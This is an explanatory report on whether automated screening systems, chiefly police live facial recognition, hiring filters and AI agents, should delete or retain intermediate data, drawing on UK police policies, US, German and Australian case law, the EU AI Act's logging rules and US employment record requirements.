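# Deleting or keeping the intermediate data of automated screening

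## What screening systems produce, keep and delete

Automated screening means checking many people, items or messages by machine to flag a few for action. Police forces screen faces in a shopping street for wanted people. Employers screen job applications, social media companies screen posts, and AI companies screen what people type to their chatbots. Most of what these systems check is of no interest to their operators.

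A screening system produces intermediate data between its input and its result, such as numerical descriptions of faces, scores, lists of candidates, drafts, and notes that an AI model writes while it works. Records of everyone and everything the system did not flag are also intermediate data. Deleting this data protects the people who went through the system, most of whom have done nothing wrong. But it may also remove the only evidence that the system makes mistakes, that it makes more of them with some groups than with others, or that its operator abuses it. An organisation therefore has to decide how much of this data to keep, in what form, and for how long.

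This section starts with British police use of live facial recognition because the forces publish their procedures in detail. For most kinds of data, they also publish the retention period, which is how long they keep a record before deleting it.

### One face, from camera to outcome

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, which officers choose beforehand. The Metropolitan Police in London use a watchlist of about 17,000 people, mainly from custody photographs, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways,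 officers delete the watchlist within 24 hours of the end of a deployment. The photographs normally come from a much larger police collection, so the information lost is which people the police were looking for at that station on that day.

When a woman who is on no watchlist walks past, the camera records ordinary video. The software finds her face, extracts a template from it and compares that template with the ones on the watchlist. The comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert only if the score exceeds a threshold the police have set. The threshold is 0.64 in Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) and 55 in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*. These numbers are on different scales, so they can't be compared to tell which force is stricter.

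Her best score falls below the threshold, so she is a non-match and the software deletes her template immediately. Under the national guidance, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, this deletion should be automatic. The Metropolitan Police's system also blurs the images of people it has not matched, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a ruling that upheld the force's policy.

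A person's picture can be kept longer than the template made from it. British Transport Police and Dorset Police both keep the cameras' ordinary video for up to 31 days, and longer if a criminal investigation or a complaint requires it. British Transport Police do not count this footage as biometric data. That is reasonable, but anyone with clear footage and the right software can make the templates again. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this for its study *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), running video from five police deployments in 2022 through software from a different company. A template without a picture is much less useful to a later investigator, because each algorithm has its own kind of template and a force that changes its algorithm has to make new ones from the original images.

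If the woman's score had exceeded the threshold, an operator and an officer on the street would have seen her face next to the watchlist picture. They would have decided whether to stop her, and the software would have recorded their decision. Sometimes nobody establishes who the person was, and British Transport Police publish a separate count of these unconfirmed alerts. Sometimes officers establish it by stopping the person. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to a picture of his brother. According to the High Court, officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

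British Transport Police and Dorset Police delete the biometric data from alerts within 24 hours of the deployment, though British Transport Police makes exceptions for investigations and complaints. The College of Policing also says false alerts should be deleted as soon as possible, but it allows up to 31 days, partly so that people can use their legal right to see the data held on them. Keeping the data longer is worse for privacy in general, but may be better for a person whom the police wrongly stopped.

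The records kept longest are mostly about the police themselves. British Transport Police log every user action in the system and keep the log under the general rules for police information. They also keep a register of deployments, with the commanders' names, the place and time, watchlist statistics, and the number of true and false alerts broken down by perceived age, sex and race.

These arrangements may change. The government promised a specific law, an independent watchdog and a legal code of practice in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026). The announcement contains no retention periods.

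### The same steps in other systems

A hiring filter extracts skills, dates and job titles from a CV, scores them against the vacancy and passes applications above a cut-off to a recruiter. It leaves behind the extracted text, and the scores and rankings of applicants nobody called.

A content classifier on a social media platform scores how likely a post is to break each of the platform's rules. If a score is above a threshold, the platform removes the post or sends it to a human moderator. This process leaves behind the scores, any notes from the moderator and perhaps a copy of the post.

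AI agents fit the scheme less neatly. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. An agent that checks a company's invoices for fraud will open files, run searches, draft a list of suspicious payments and write a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. The process may involve no score or threshold, only a judgement in words. In that case, the trace and the list of the agent's actions are almost all that anyone can examine afterwards.

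### Four outcomes and two rates

Any screening decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a correct alert, and a false positive is an alert that the system should not have raised. A false negative is a case that the system should have flagged but missed. A true negative is a correct non-match. Here is an invented deployment in which 10,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist:

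| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Not on the watchlist | 5 (false positives) | 9,975 (true negatives) | 9,980 |
| Total | 23 | 9,977 | 10,000 |

The true positive identification rate is the share of passing people on the watchlist whom the system correctly flags (here 18 out of 20, or 90%). The false positive identification rate is the share of passing people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly flags (5 out of 9,980, or about 1 in 2,000). Police forces usually publish a "false alert rate", which divides the number of false alerts by the number of people who passed (5 out of 10,000). This is almost the same as the false positive identification rate because so few people in a crowd are on the watchlist.

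Both rates can look excellent even when many alerts are wrong. In the invented deployment, 5 of the 23 alerts are false, more than a fifth, because the system had 9,980 chances to make a false match and only 20 to make a true one. Dorset Police mention the proportion of alerts that are false as a possible measure of how useful a system is.

Neither rate is a fixed property of the software. The National Physical Laboratory writes the false positive rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of images on the watchlist and T is the threshold. Every extra image is another chance of a false match, so while the rate is small it grows in proportion to the list:

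FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, but the true positive rate hardly changes. Raising the threshold reduces both false alerts and the true positive rate. For the software it tested, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory expected about 1 false alert in 830 at a threshold of 45 and 1 in 20,000 at a threshold of 60. The true positive rate fell from 94% to 87% over the same range. The police have to decide how many missed suspects to accept in order to avoid stopping one innocent person. Essex Police run their system at 55. The police's chief scientific adviser had told them not to go below 50 without exceptional need, and not to go above 55 because the system would miss too many dangerous people.

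After the deployment, the officers know about the 23 alerts and have usually found out which were right. They know only the approximate number of other people who passed the cameras. The software has already deleted the templates of those 9,977 people, including the two it missed. A force can therefore estimate its false alert rate from ordinary operations, as the Metropolitan Police did when they reported 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces, but it cannot work out its true positive rate this way. To measure that rate, it needs a seeded test, in which known people, often police staff, go on a special watchlist and walk past the cameras. Keeping all 9,977 templates would not be enough to reveal the misses, because somebody would still have to search them again with a lower threshold or better software and then check the results.

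### Ways of not keeping data

An organisation that says "we don't keep it" may mean several different things. It may never have recorded the data. Essex Police, for example, do not normally collect figures on the demographic make-up of their watchlists, so an analyst who later wants those figures has no data to use.

Immediate deletion applies to data that has been created and used. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on facial recognition, described it in The Star as "a very, very fleeting engagement of two biometric templates". Deletion after a fixed period allows the data to be reviewed until then, which helps people who complain within 24 hours or 31 days but not those who learn of the problem later.

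Pseudonymising means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately, so anyone who has the key can undo the protection. In the video that the National Physical Laboratory used, 401 volunteers wearing badges with reference numbers walked through the crowds. The Metropolitan Police's data office keeps the table that links the numbers to names so that volunteers can still exercise their rights over their own data.

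An organisation can also keep only totals, like the figures in a police register. Nobody can use a total such as "five false alerts" to recover the five faces or to check whether all five alerts were really false.

Two principles of data protection law affect this choice. Storage limitation means that an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Accountability means that the organisation is responsible for following data protection law and must be able to show that it does. The two conflict less often than one might expect, because an organisation can demonstrate much of its compliance with documents that contain nothing about the people it screened. For example, the College of Policing says that British police must have a policy document that explains their approach to retention and erasure and indicates how long they are likely to keep the data. Some laws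 also require logs of what a system and its users did. The choice is harder when only the personal data itself would show whether the organisation behaved properly.

### What an auditor may want to know

Suppose that someone from outside comes to examine a screening system after the event. What they need depends on what they are asking.

They may ask whether a particular decision was right. To judge Thompson's stop, they would need the image from the street, his brother's picture, the score and the officers' account of why they acted. The records of everyone else who walked past London Bridge that day would add very little.

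Checking whether errors are uneven between groups requires a large number of cases and some way of telling which group each person belongs to. The register that British Transport Police keep would give an auditor the number of false alerts by perceived race. It has no count of how many people of each race walked past, so the auditor could not calculate a false positive rate for each group.

An auditor checking for misuse by an operator would need records other than the faces of the crowd. If an officer had improperly added a former partner to a watchlist, the auditor would want the watchlist, which the police delete within a day, or failing that, a record of who added each name and why.

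Finally, an auditor may want to know what the system did: which software version was running, what threshold it used, how the engineers had calibrated the cameras, and the order of events. This list is fairly short for a police camera, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody watched, and reconstructing them could be most of the audit.

People tend to want different things done with the data depending on which questions on this list worry them. Some want organisations to delete intermediate data as soon as the result exists, because deleted data cannot leak or be put to a new use. Others want organisations to keep the record but restrict who can see it, so that investigators can examine it later. A more recent proposal is to keep only evidence of how the system behaved, such as test results, totals and tamper-evident logs (logs designed to make later changes or deletions detectable),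 so that outsiders can check the system without reading about the people it screened.

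## The case for immediate deletion

The simplest way to protect people whom a screening system did not flag is to delete their data as soon as the comparison is over. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police promise that if a passer-by is not wanted, "their biometrics are immediately and permanently deleted". Some AI companies make a similar promise, called zero data retention, about what their customers type.

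### What deletion rules out

Once a template is deleted, nobody can steal it, staff cannot look it up out of curiosity, and a court cannot order the operator to hand it over. Access rules give some of the same protection, but only while the people in charge keep to them. A new police chief can relax the rules on who may search a database, but cannot recover templates that were deleted under the previous chief.

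Deletion also prevents reuse, which may be the strongest point in its favour. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the danger of reuse in *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a summary of its ruling on police cameras that read number plates. Police who check passing cars only to find stolen ones learn little about anybody else. If they use the same readings to work out where people travel, the intrusion becomes much more serious.

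The argument is stronger for faces than for most data, because people can change a leaked password but not a leaked face. "We can't change our face," said Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, in *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator. Most of the faces also belong to people the operator has no interest in. In the previous section's invented deployment, keeping everything would mean storing 9,977 people's templates after a search that produced 23 alerts.

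### The drug dog

A stronger version of the argument in American law is that some kinds of check do not invade privacy at all. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so the police need no warrant or grounds for suspicion if what they do counts as neither.

The doctrine began with *United States v. Place* (1983), in which federal agents had taken a traveller's luggage so that a drug-detection dog could sniff it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search, because the handler did not have to open the bag and the sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, a contraband item". The traveller still won the case, because the agents had held his luggage for 90 minutes.

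A year later, in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a chemical test on white powder from a parcel. The test could show whether the powder was cocaine and nothing else, "not even whether the substance was sugar or talcum powder". The Court found that the test invaded no privacy that the law protects, because a positive result would reveal only the possession of cocaine, in which the law recognises no legitimate interest, and a negative result would reveal nothing of special interest.

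In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to a driver whom police had stopped for speeding. The Court assumed that they had no reason to suspect him of carrying drugs. While one trooper wrote a warning ticket, another walked a dog around the car, and the dog alerted at the boot. The Court distinguished the dog from the thermal camera that police had pointed at a house in an earlier case, *Kyllo v. United States*, because the camera could detect lawful activity, such as when someone took a bath.

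A facial recognition system that keeps only its matches is much like a sniffer dog. It examines everyone, but the operator gets only a yes or no for each person, and for nearly everyone the answer is no. If the software then discards the image, the template and the score, the police learn as little about an innocent passer-by as they do about a suitcase of clothes when the dog doesn't react.

The resemblance weakens when there is a match. A dog's alert is supposed to indicate something nobody may possess, and in Jacobsen the Court expressly confined its discussion to contraband. A face match shows that a particular person is in a particular place, which is usually lawful. The Metropolitan Police describe putting a registered sex offender on a watchlist so that officers could check whether he was obeying a court order. When the cameras picked him out in Lewisham in July 2025, the match showed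 only that he was there, which was lawful. Officers then found that he was using a private browsing application, and he went to prison. The check may well have been justified, but the justification has to come from the court order and the danger he posed, not from the match.

No one can train a dog to report which books are in a suitcase. A camera captures everything in front of it, and an engineer can change a setting so that the system keeps the templates. A court that asked what the device could detect, as the judges did with the thermal camera, might not be satisfied by the operator's choice to discard most of the information.

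Dogs also make mistakes. Justice David Souter, dissenting in Caballes, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. The majority replied that the case record contained no evidence on error rates, and that nobody had argued that a false alert in itself reveals anything private. That defence is thin, because the alert allows officers to search an innocent driver's boot. Facial recognition can do better than the dogs. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests and counted 10 false alerts in the same year, so at most about 1 alert in 100 was false.

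Dissenting in Jacobsen, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect cocaine on a person, and police "setting up such a device on a street corner and scanning all passersby". Under the Court's reasoning, the Fourth Amendment would not prevent this, because a check that is not a search needs no justification, however many people go through it. Brennan preferred to call such checks searches and then consider how little they reveal when deciding whether they are reasonable. Courts in Germany and Australia have since come to treat deletion in much the same way.

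### Germany's two answers

In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down two German states' laws on number-plate scanning, mainly because they did not make clear what the police could use the cameras for. But the court also held that scanning did not interfere with a driver's rights if the system compared the plate promptly, found no match and deleted the data at once. Law and technology had to ensure that the data stayed anonymous and that nobody could trace it afterwards. Police forces that met these conditions could avoid the constitutional question for most drivers.

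A man who regularly drove on Bavarian motorways asked the courts to stop police cameras from reading his number plate. Germany's highest administrative court rejected his case. It found that the cameras did not interfere with his rights if they produced no match, or if they produced a false match that an officer then deleted.

In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court departed from its earlier ruling by five votes to two. It held that an automatic plate check interferes with the rights of everyone whose plate the camera reads, even if the system deletes the data immediately.

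Their main reason was that the police mean to check everyone. The Court had long accepted that there is no interference when a system picks up someone's data by accident, for technical reasons, and deletes it before anybody takes an interest in it. Number-plate cameras are different because the police cannot find the wanted cars without reading all the others. The police therefore also intend to check the drivers who produce no match.

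The judges also noted that a driver being checked may continue unhindered only if the police files contain nothing relevant. The same is true of a traveller at a border post, who has still been checked even if the guard reads the passport, waves them through and forgets their name. The Court considered it essential to a free society that people can move about without the state arbitrarily registering their movements, and "without having to prove their integrity as law-abiding citizens".

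The Court contrasted this with speed cameras, which monitor every car but record a plate only after they detect a violation. But a face or plate recognition system has to read the identifying feature before it can tell whether the person is of interest.

The judges still wrote that deletion, the speed of the check and the fact that nobody learned of the data "significantly lessened" the weight of the interference. They also counted in the cameras' favour that number plates are public and less personal than faces, which suggests that they would judge facial recognition more strictly. But the checks were secret and covered many people who had given no cause for them, so the judges found that the interference was of considerable weight overall. The police therefore need a sufficiently specific reason for using the cameras, an aim important enough to justify them, and a list of wanted plates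 that fits that aim. They must also delete non-matches without undue delay. Ten years earlier, in 2008, deletion had exempted the police from these requirements.

### Four milliseconds in a hardware shop

An Australian dispute tested whether a very brief face scan counts as collecting personal information. Between November 2018 and November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition to look for repeat offenders and others it considered a threat. According to the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, the system operated in 63 stores and captured the face of everyone who entered, probably hundreds of thousands of people. A computer in the store made a template of each face and compared it with the company's list. If there was no match, the computer deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

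The Privacy Commissioner found in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting sensitive information without consent. Bunnings argued that it had not collected anything from people who didn't match, since their data had only passed through the computer's working memory. The Administrative Review Tribunal rejected this argument on 4 February 2026. According to the law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, the tribunal reasoned that a "collection" has no minimum duration and depends on why the company took the data, however long it held it. This is close to the German view, although the tribunal was interpreting a statute and the German judges were interpreting a constitution.

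The tribunal nevertheless overturned the Commissioner's main finding. Australian law allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with unlawful activity affecting its business. The tribunal thought that Bunnings could reasonably believe this, partly because it deleted the data so quickly. As KWM explain, keeping the data only in working memory reduced the risk of cyber-attacks and other misuse, and both sides agreed that nobody could regenerate the faces from that memory. Another law firm's analysis, Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, also lists near-instant deletion among the protections that outweighed the intrusion.

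The ruling is narrower than a general approval of scanning with deletion. The tribunal decided only that Bunnings had reasonable grounds to think facial recognition was necessary, not that it objectively was. It relied heavily on the violence in the company's stores, their size and many entrances, and the axes and screwdrivers on the shelves. It also upheld the finding that Bunnings had not told customers properly about the system. Kind announced in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not appealed, and quoted the tribunal's description of the technology as "a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals". The next test is a case about the retailer Kmart, which the tribunal will hear in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

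### Whether deletion undoes the scan

Campaigners against facial recognition think that a promise to delete data does not address their main objection. In Britain, people do not normally have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch argues in its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that live facial recognition reverses this principle by putting innocent people through mass identity checks without suspicion. By the time the software deletes a template, the check has already happened. The group also points out that the system retains photos of the people it flags, even if the police take no further action.

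Part of the harm may come from knowing that the cameras are there. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cannot see what the software deletes, and may stay at home whatever the force's policy is. The German judges thought that mass checks could make people feel watched, and that a check intruded on a driver's freedom just as much if the driver did not know about it.

Supporters of deletion can accept all this and reply that deletion limits what police can later do with the scan. A force that deletes its non-matches cannot use them a month later to list everyone who attended the demonstration, which matters a great deal to those who did. But this holds only if the force deletes the pictures as well as the templates. British forces that delete templates at once may keep the ordinary video for up to 31 days, and with suitable software they could scan the faces in it again.

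The campaigners' objection supports scanning fewer people, not keeping more data about them. Big Brother Watch want Parliament to ban live facial recognition, or at least to restrict it as tightly as the European Union does. If the scanning goes ahead anyway, the people they are worried about are better off without a record of it.

Deletion may lead to more scanning. Because it makes each check less intrusive, a court or regulator can more easily approve the system, and the operator can then check many more people. *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, a Monash University commentary, expresses this worry in its title. The British government plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans five-fold, according to Big Brother Watch. Deletion limits what happens to each person's data but not how many people are checked, so that limit has to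 come from elsewhere, as it does in the German ruling.

### The records that have to remain

Even the courts that rely on deletion want operators to keep some records. The German judges approved the requirement that police erase non-matching plates, but found the Bavarian law unconstitutional partly because it did not require officers to document why they used the cameras. They wanted officers to record what information had prompted each operation and which police files were chosen for the comparison.

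The Court gave several reasons for documenting the checks. Officers who have to account for a decision are likely to make it more carefully. The data protection officer can supervise the checks only if they are documented, and administrative courts can review them more easily. Documentation matters more than usual here because the police run the checks in secret, so most drivers never learn of anything to complain about. Drivers have a legal right to ask what data the police hold on them, but the Court conceded that this would rarely help with number-plate checks. One obvious reason is that the data are deleted promptly, so a driver who asks will find nothing left to see.

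The tribunal also found that Bunnings should have carried out a formal, structured and documented assessment of the privacy risks before it switched the system on. Bunnings had taken some precautions, but KWM report that without such an assessment it was difficult to show that it had properly considered the privacy effects.

Supporters of deletion give up little by accepting these duties, because the documents describe the operator's decisions and need not identify anyone who walked past. The documents would help an auditor find out why the police had set up a camera or who had approved the watchlist, but they would be much less help in finding out whom the system had missed. The tribunal accepted that Bunnings' system worked well, partly because it had produced a significant number of matches and alerts, but that number does not include the known offenders who walked in unnoticed.

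Deletion is also hard to audit afterwards. An empty memory looks the same whether the software erased the only copy of a face or someone had saved another copy first, so to be sure, an auditor has to examine the system while it is running.

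## The case for keeping records

Once an operator has deleted its intermediate data, neither the operator nor the person complaining can show whether a complaint is right. People who would rather keep the data and restrict access to it give four reasons.

One reason to keep records is that nobody can contest a decision after its basis has been deleted. Suppose a hiring filter misreads the dates on an applicant's CV and rejects her for having been out of work for six years. If the employer has kept the text that the filter extracted, her lawyer can find the mistake in minutes. With only the word "rejected" on file, she can prove only that the filter turned her down. Laws that entitle people to an explanation, such as the EU's Digital Services Act for users whose posts a platform removes, are of limited use if the operator no longer knows why it made its decision.

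Another reason is that people usually find errors by looking back over many cases. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, where the system performs worse on busy night shifts. No single patient's record would reveal this, so someone has to compare many shifts. They will probably think of doing so only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late if the hospital had deleted its data after every shift.

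Record-keeping may also make operators behave better. Germany's constitutional judges expected police officers to decide more carefully if they had to account for their decisions. The same may be true of a bank employee who is supposed to review an AI model's credit recommendations. If the bank logs who approved each one and when, a manager can see if someone approved ninety in ten minutes. When software such as Axon's Draft One writes the first version of a police report, saving that draft lets a supervisor see what the officer changed.

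Finally, people can run a new test only on data that still exists. The National Physical Laboratory could test newer facial recognition software on video of crowds from 2022 because somebody had kept it. A police force that has deleted its footage can still have volunteers walk past a camera, but that tests only its current system. Similarly, if a hiring filter rejected an applicant in March and a new version replaced it in June, testing the new version does little to help that applicant.

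These reasons justify keeping different records. Only the search for patterns and the new tests require data on large numbers of people, including those the system did not flag. Someone could therefore accept the other reasons and still want a police force to delete its non-matches. European law comes close to this position.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk, so the category includes many screening systems.

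The logging rule, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system has become risky or changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) monitor the product after the sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it operates.

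For most systems the article gives only these purposes, and providers have to work out what to log. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Record keeping*, suggests logging inputs and outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes users make. It also advises organisations to define who can see the logs. A provider could comply with the article by logging much less than this, or by logging more, including every CV.

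Two other articles require deployers and providers to keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets an almost identical rule for providers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

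Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. An employer that runs a hiring filter on its own servers has to keep the logs itself. If the vendor runs the filter in the cloud and gives the employer only a ranked list, the vendor may be the only one with a duty to keep the logs. An employer that expects to defend its decisions would be wise to settle in the contract who keeps the logs.

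### Matches only

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Under Article 12(3), the system must be able to log at least four things:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked people
- "the input data for which the search has led to a match"
- who verified the results

In the invented deployment from the first section, 10,000 people walked past a camera and the system raised 23 alerts. The minimum log would contain the times, the watchlist, the 23 faces and the names of the officers who checked them. It would not contain the other 9,977 faces, including those of the two wanted people the system missed. An investigator could use the log to examine the false positives but not the false negatives.

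This is a minimum, so the article does not forbid a force from logging more. But a force that wanted to keep the faces of thousands of passers-by would have to justify doing so under data protection law, and could not argue that Article 12(3) required it.

The article still goes further than current British practice. British Transport Police and Dorset Police delete the biometric data from alerts within 24 hours of a deployment, while an EU police force would normally have to keep its matches for six months. The longer period would help someone like Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched to his brother, if he took a few weeks to find a lawyer. But the police would also keep a record of an innocent man's face for those six months because of a software error.

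The watchlist is a harder case, because Article 12 does not specify whether the log must contain a copy of it or only identify it. If the log refers to "watchlist 14, version 3" and the police delete that list the next day, nobody can later check whether a particular person should have been on it.

The Act also requires deletion in one situation. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative one whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. If the authority refuses, Article 26 requires the police to stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. This protects the people in the footage, but the police must still document each use in the police file and show the documentation to regulators on request, so a record of the search remains.

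### When the duties begin

None of these logging duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring filters and facial recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of the three logging articles.

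Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the system, so a vendor that sells one copy of a hiring filter in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without adding logs. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore buy facial recognition in 2027 and have no duty under the AI Act to keep logs from it until 2030.

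The EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep such delays as short as possible, according to *EDPB*, a summary of their joint opinion by Croatia's regulator, AZOP. A provider that finds logging expensive now has a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged.

The same regulation gave the EU's AI Office the power to order operators of the systems it supervises to retain any data needed to assess compliance, and this power may matter sooner. The systems it supervises are mainly those whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its records during an investigation, but it cannot recover records already deleted.

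### Whether this conflicts with data protection law

A log of matches contains people's faces, and a log from a hiring filter may contain their employment history. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore also applies to these logs, though police forces fall under a separate directive with similar principles. One law sets a minimum retention period of six months, while the GDPR's storage limitation rule sets a maximum without giving a number.

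Under the AI Act, data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act, and the six-month minimum retention period applies only if no other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". This does not necessarily give the GDPR priority, because the reasoning is circular. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data for as long as necessary, and a law that requires the organisation to keep the data can make keeping it necessary.

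Lawyers who see no serious conflict base their argument on the AI Act. According to datenschutz notizen, "necessity" is hard to quantify, so companies should welcome a statutory figure to put in their retention schedules. On this view, the six-month rule helps a company comply with the GDPR, because the company can cite it to justify the period it has chosen.

Others start from the GDPR and the rights it gives individuals. Voss (2022), a Member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, listed storage limitation and record-keeping among possible clashes between the two laws, but stressed that these were only potential overlaps and asked for legal advice on them. The IAPP's *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison of the two laws by an association of privacy professionals, warns that personal data in logs may make it harder for people to exercise their rights to access, correct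 or erase their data, or to object to its use. Fazlioglu traces the "tension and inconsistency" between the laws to their different designs. The AI Act is a product safety law that governs how companies build and run a system, while the GDPR protects the rights of the person whose data it is.

Winau (2023), in *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law*, developed this point before the Act was final. She was writing about training data for hiring systems, but her argument also applies to logs. The GDPR often requires an organisation to weigh competing interests case by case, while the AI Act relies on technical standards that experts write once for everyone. Winau concluded that lawmakers had to decide how to balance the two laws, because it was not enough for them to exist side by side. The six-month rule's data protection clause leaves most of that balancing to the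 organisations that keep the logs.

The most dramatic version comes from the consultancy TechGDPR. Its *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* describes an "inescapable" conflict between deleting data now and keeping documentation for a decade. But the long-term records it covers are mainly descriptions of the system, and it says these need not contain personal data. A company can therefore keep its design documents for ten years and delete its applicants' CVs much sooner.

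The direct conflict therefore seems narrow. If a rejected applicant asks an employer to erase her data after two months, the GDPR allows the employer to refuse to the extent that a legal obligation requires it to keep the data. The remaining difficulty is that the AI Act rarely specifies what the log must contain. An employer can probably justify keeping her score, the software version and the reviewer's name, but would find it harder to justify keeping a copy of every document she uploaded, or keeping the data for three years. Lawyers may often disagree about whether the laws conflict because they have different logs in mind.

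The 2026 regulation is an example of lawmakers doing the balancing themselves. To check a system for bias, an organisation may need sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to use. A new Article 4a allows this if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access to the data, document why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also may not give other parties access, which seems to exclude outside researchers. Such checks are optional for deployers.

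IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws and might adopt them by the end of the year.

### Why hiring rules keep the rejected

People passed over by a hiring filter lose the chance of a job, whereas a facial recognition system leaves alone the people it does not flag. Those passed over therefore have the most reason to complain about a hiring filter, and American employment law protects their records from early deletion.

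Federal regulations require private employers covered by the main discrimination laws to keep applications and other hiring records for a year after making the record or the decision, whichever is later. Applicants generally have 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination charge, depending on the state, so the records should still exist when they do. Once someone files a charge, the employer has to keep all relevant records until the case is over.

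Regulators wrote this rule for paper forms and personnel files. It covers records that an employer makes or keeps, so it is debatable whether it covers a score that existed only briefly in a vendor's software. California removed most of the doubt in October 2025, when its employment regulations began requiring employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This includes the system's inputs and results, and data used to customise it for a particular employer.

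New York City took a different approach. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

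Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool puts forward 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.6. An auditor who had only the 80 successful applications could not calculate this ratio, because it depends on how many men and women applied. Those totals would be enough to calculate it, but to find out why the tool rejected so many women, the auditor would need the rejected applications.

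The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool, so it relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to change anything. It also relies on enforcement, which was weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency depended largely on complaints, and it had received very few.

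### Logs as surveillance, and logs that nobody reads

Opponents of record-keeping can point out that a log is itself a form of surveillance. A file of facial recognition matches shows where people were and when, including people the system misidentified. Under California's rule, an employer keeps a rejected applicant's data for four years, although she may never want to challenge the decision and might prefer the company to delete her data. The log also tracks staff by recording the time of every decision they make.

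Restricting access helps only while the restrictions last, so it is better to match the record to its purpose. The EU's choice to log matches but not non-matches helps a person who wants to contest a stop. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the system misses more suspects of one sex than the other, so a single retention rule is unlikely to suit both.

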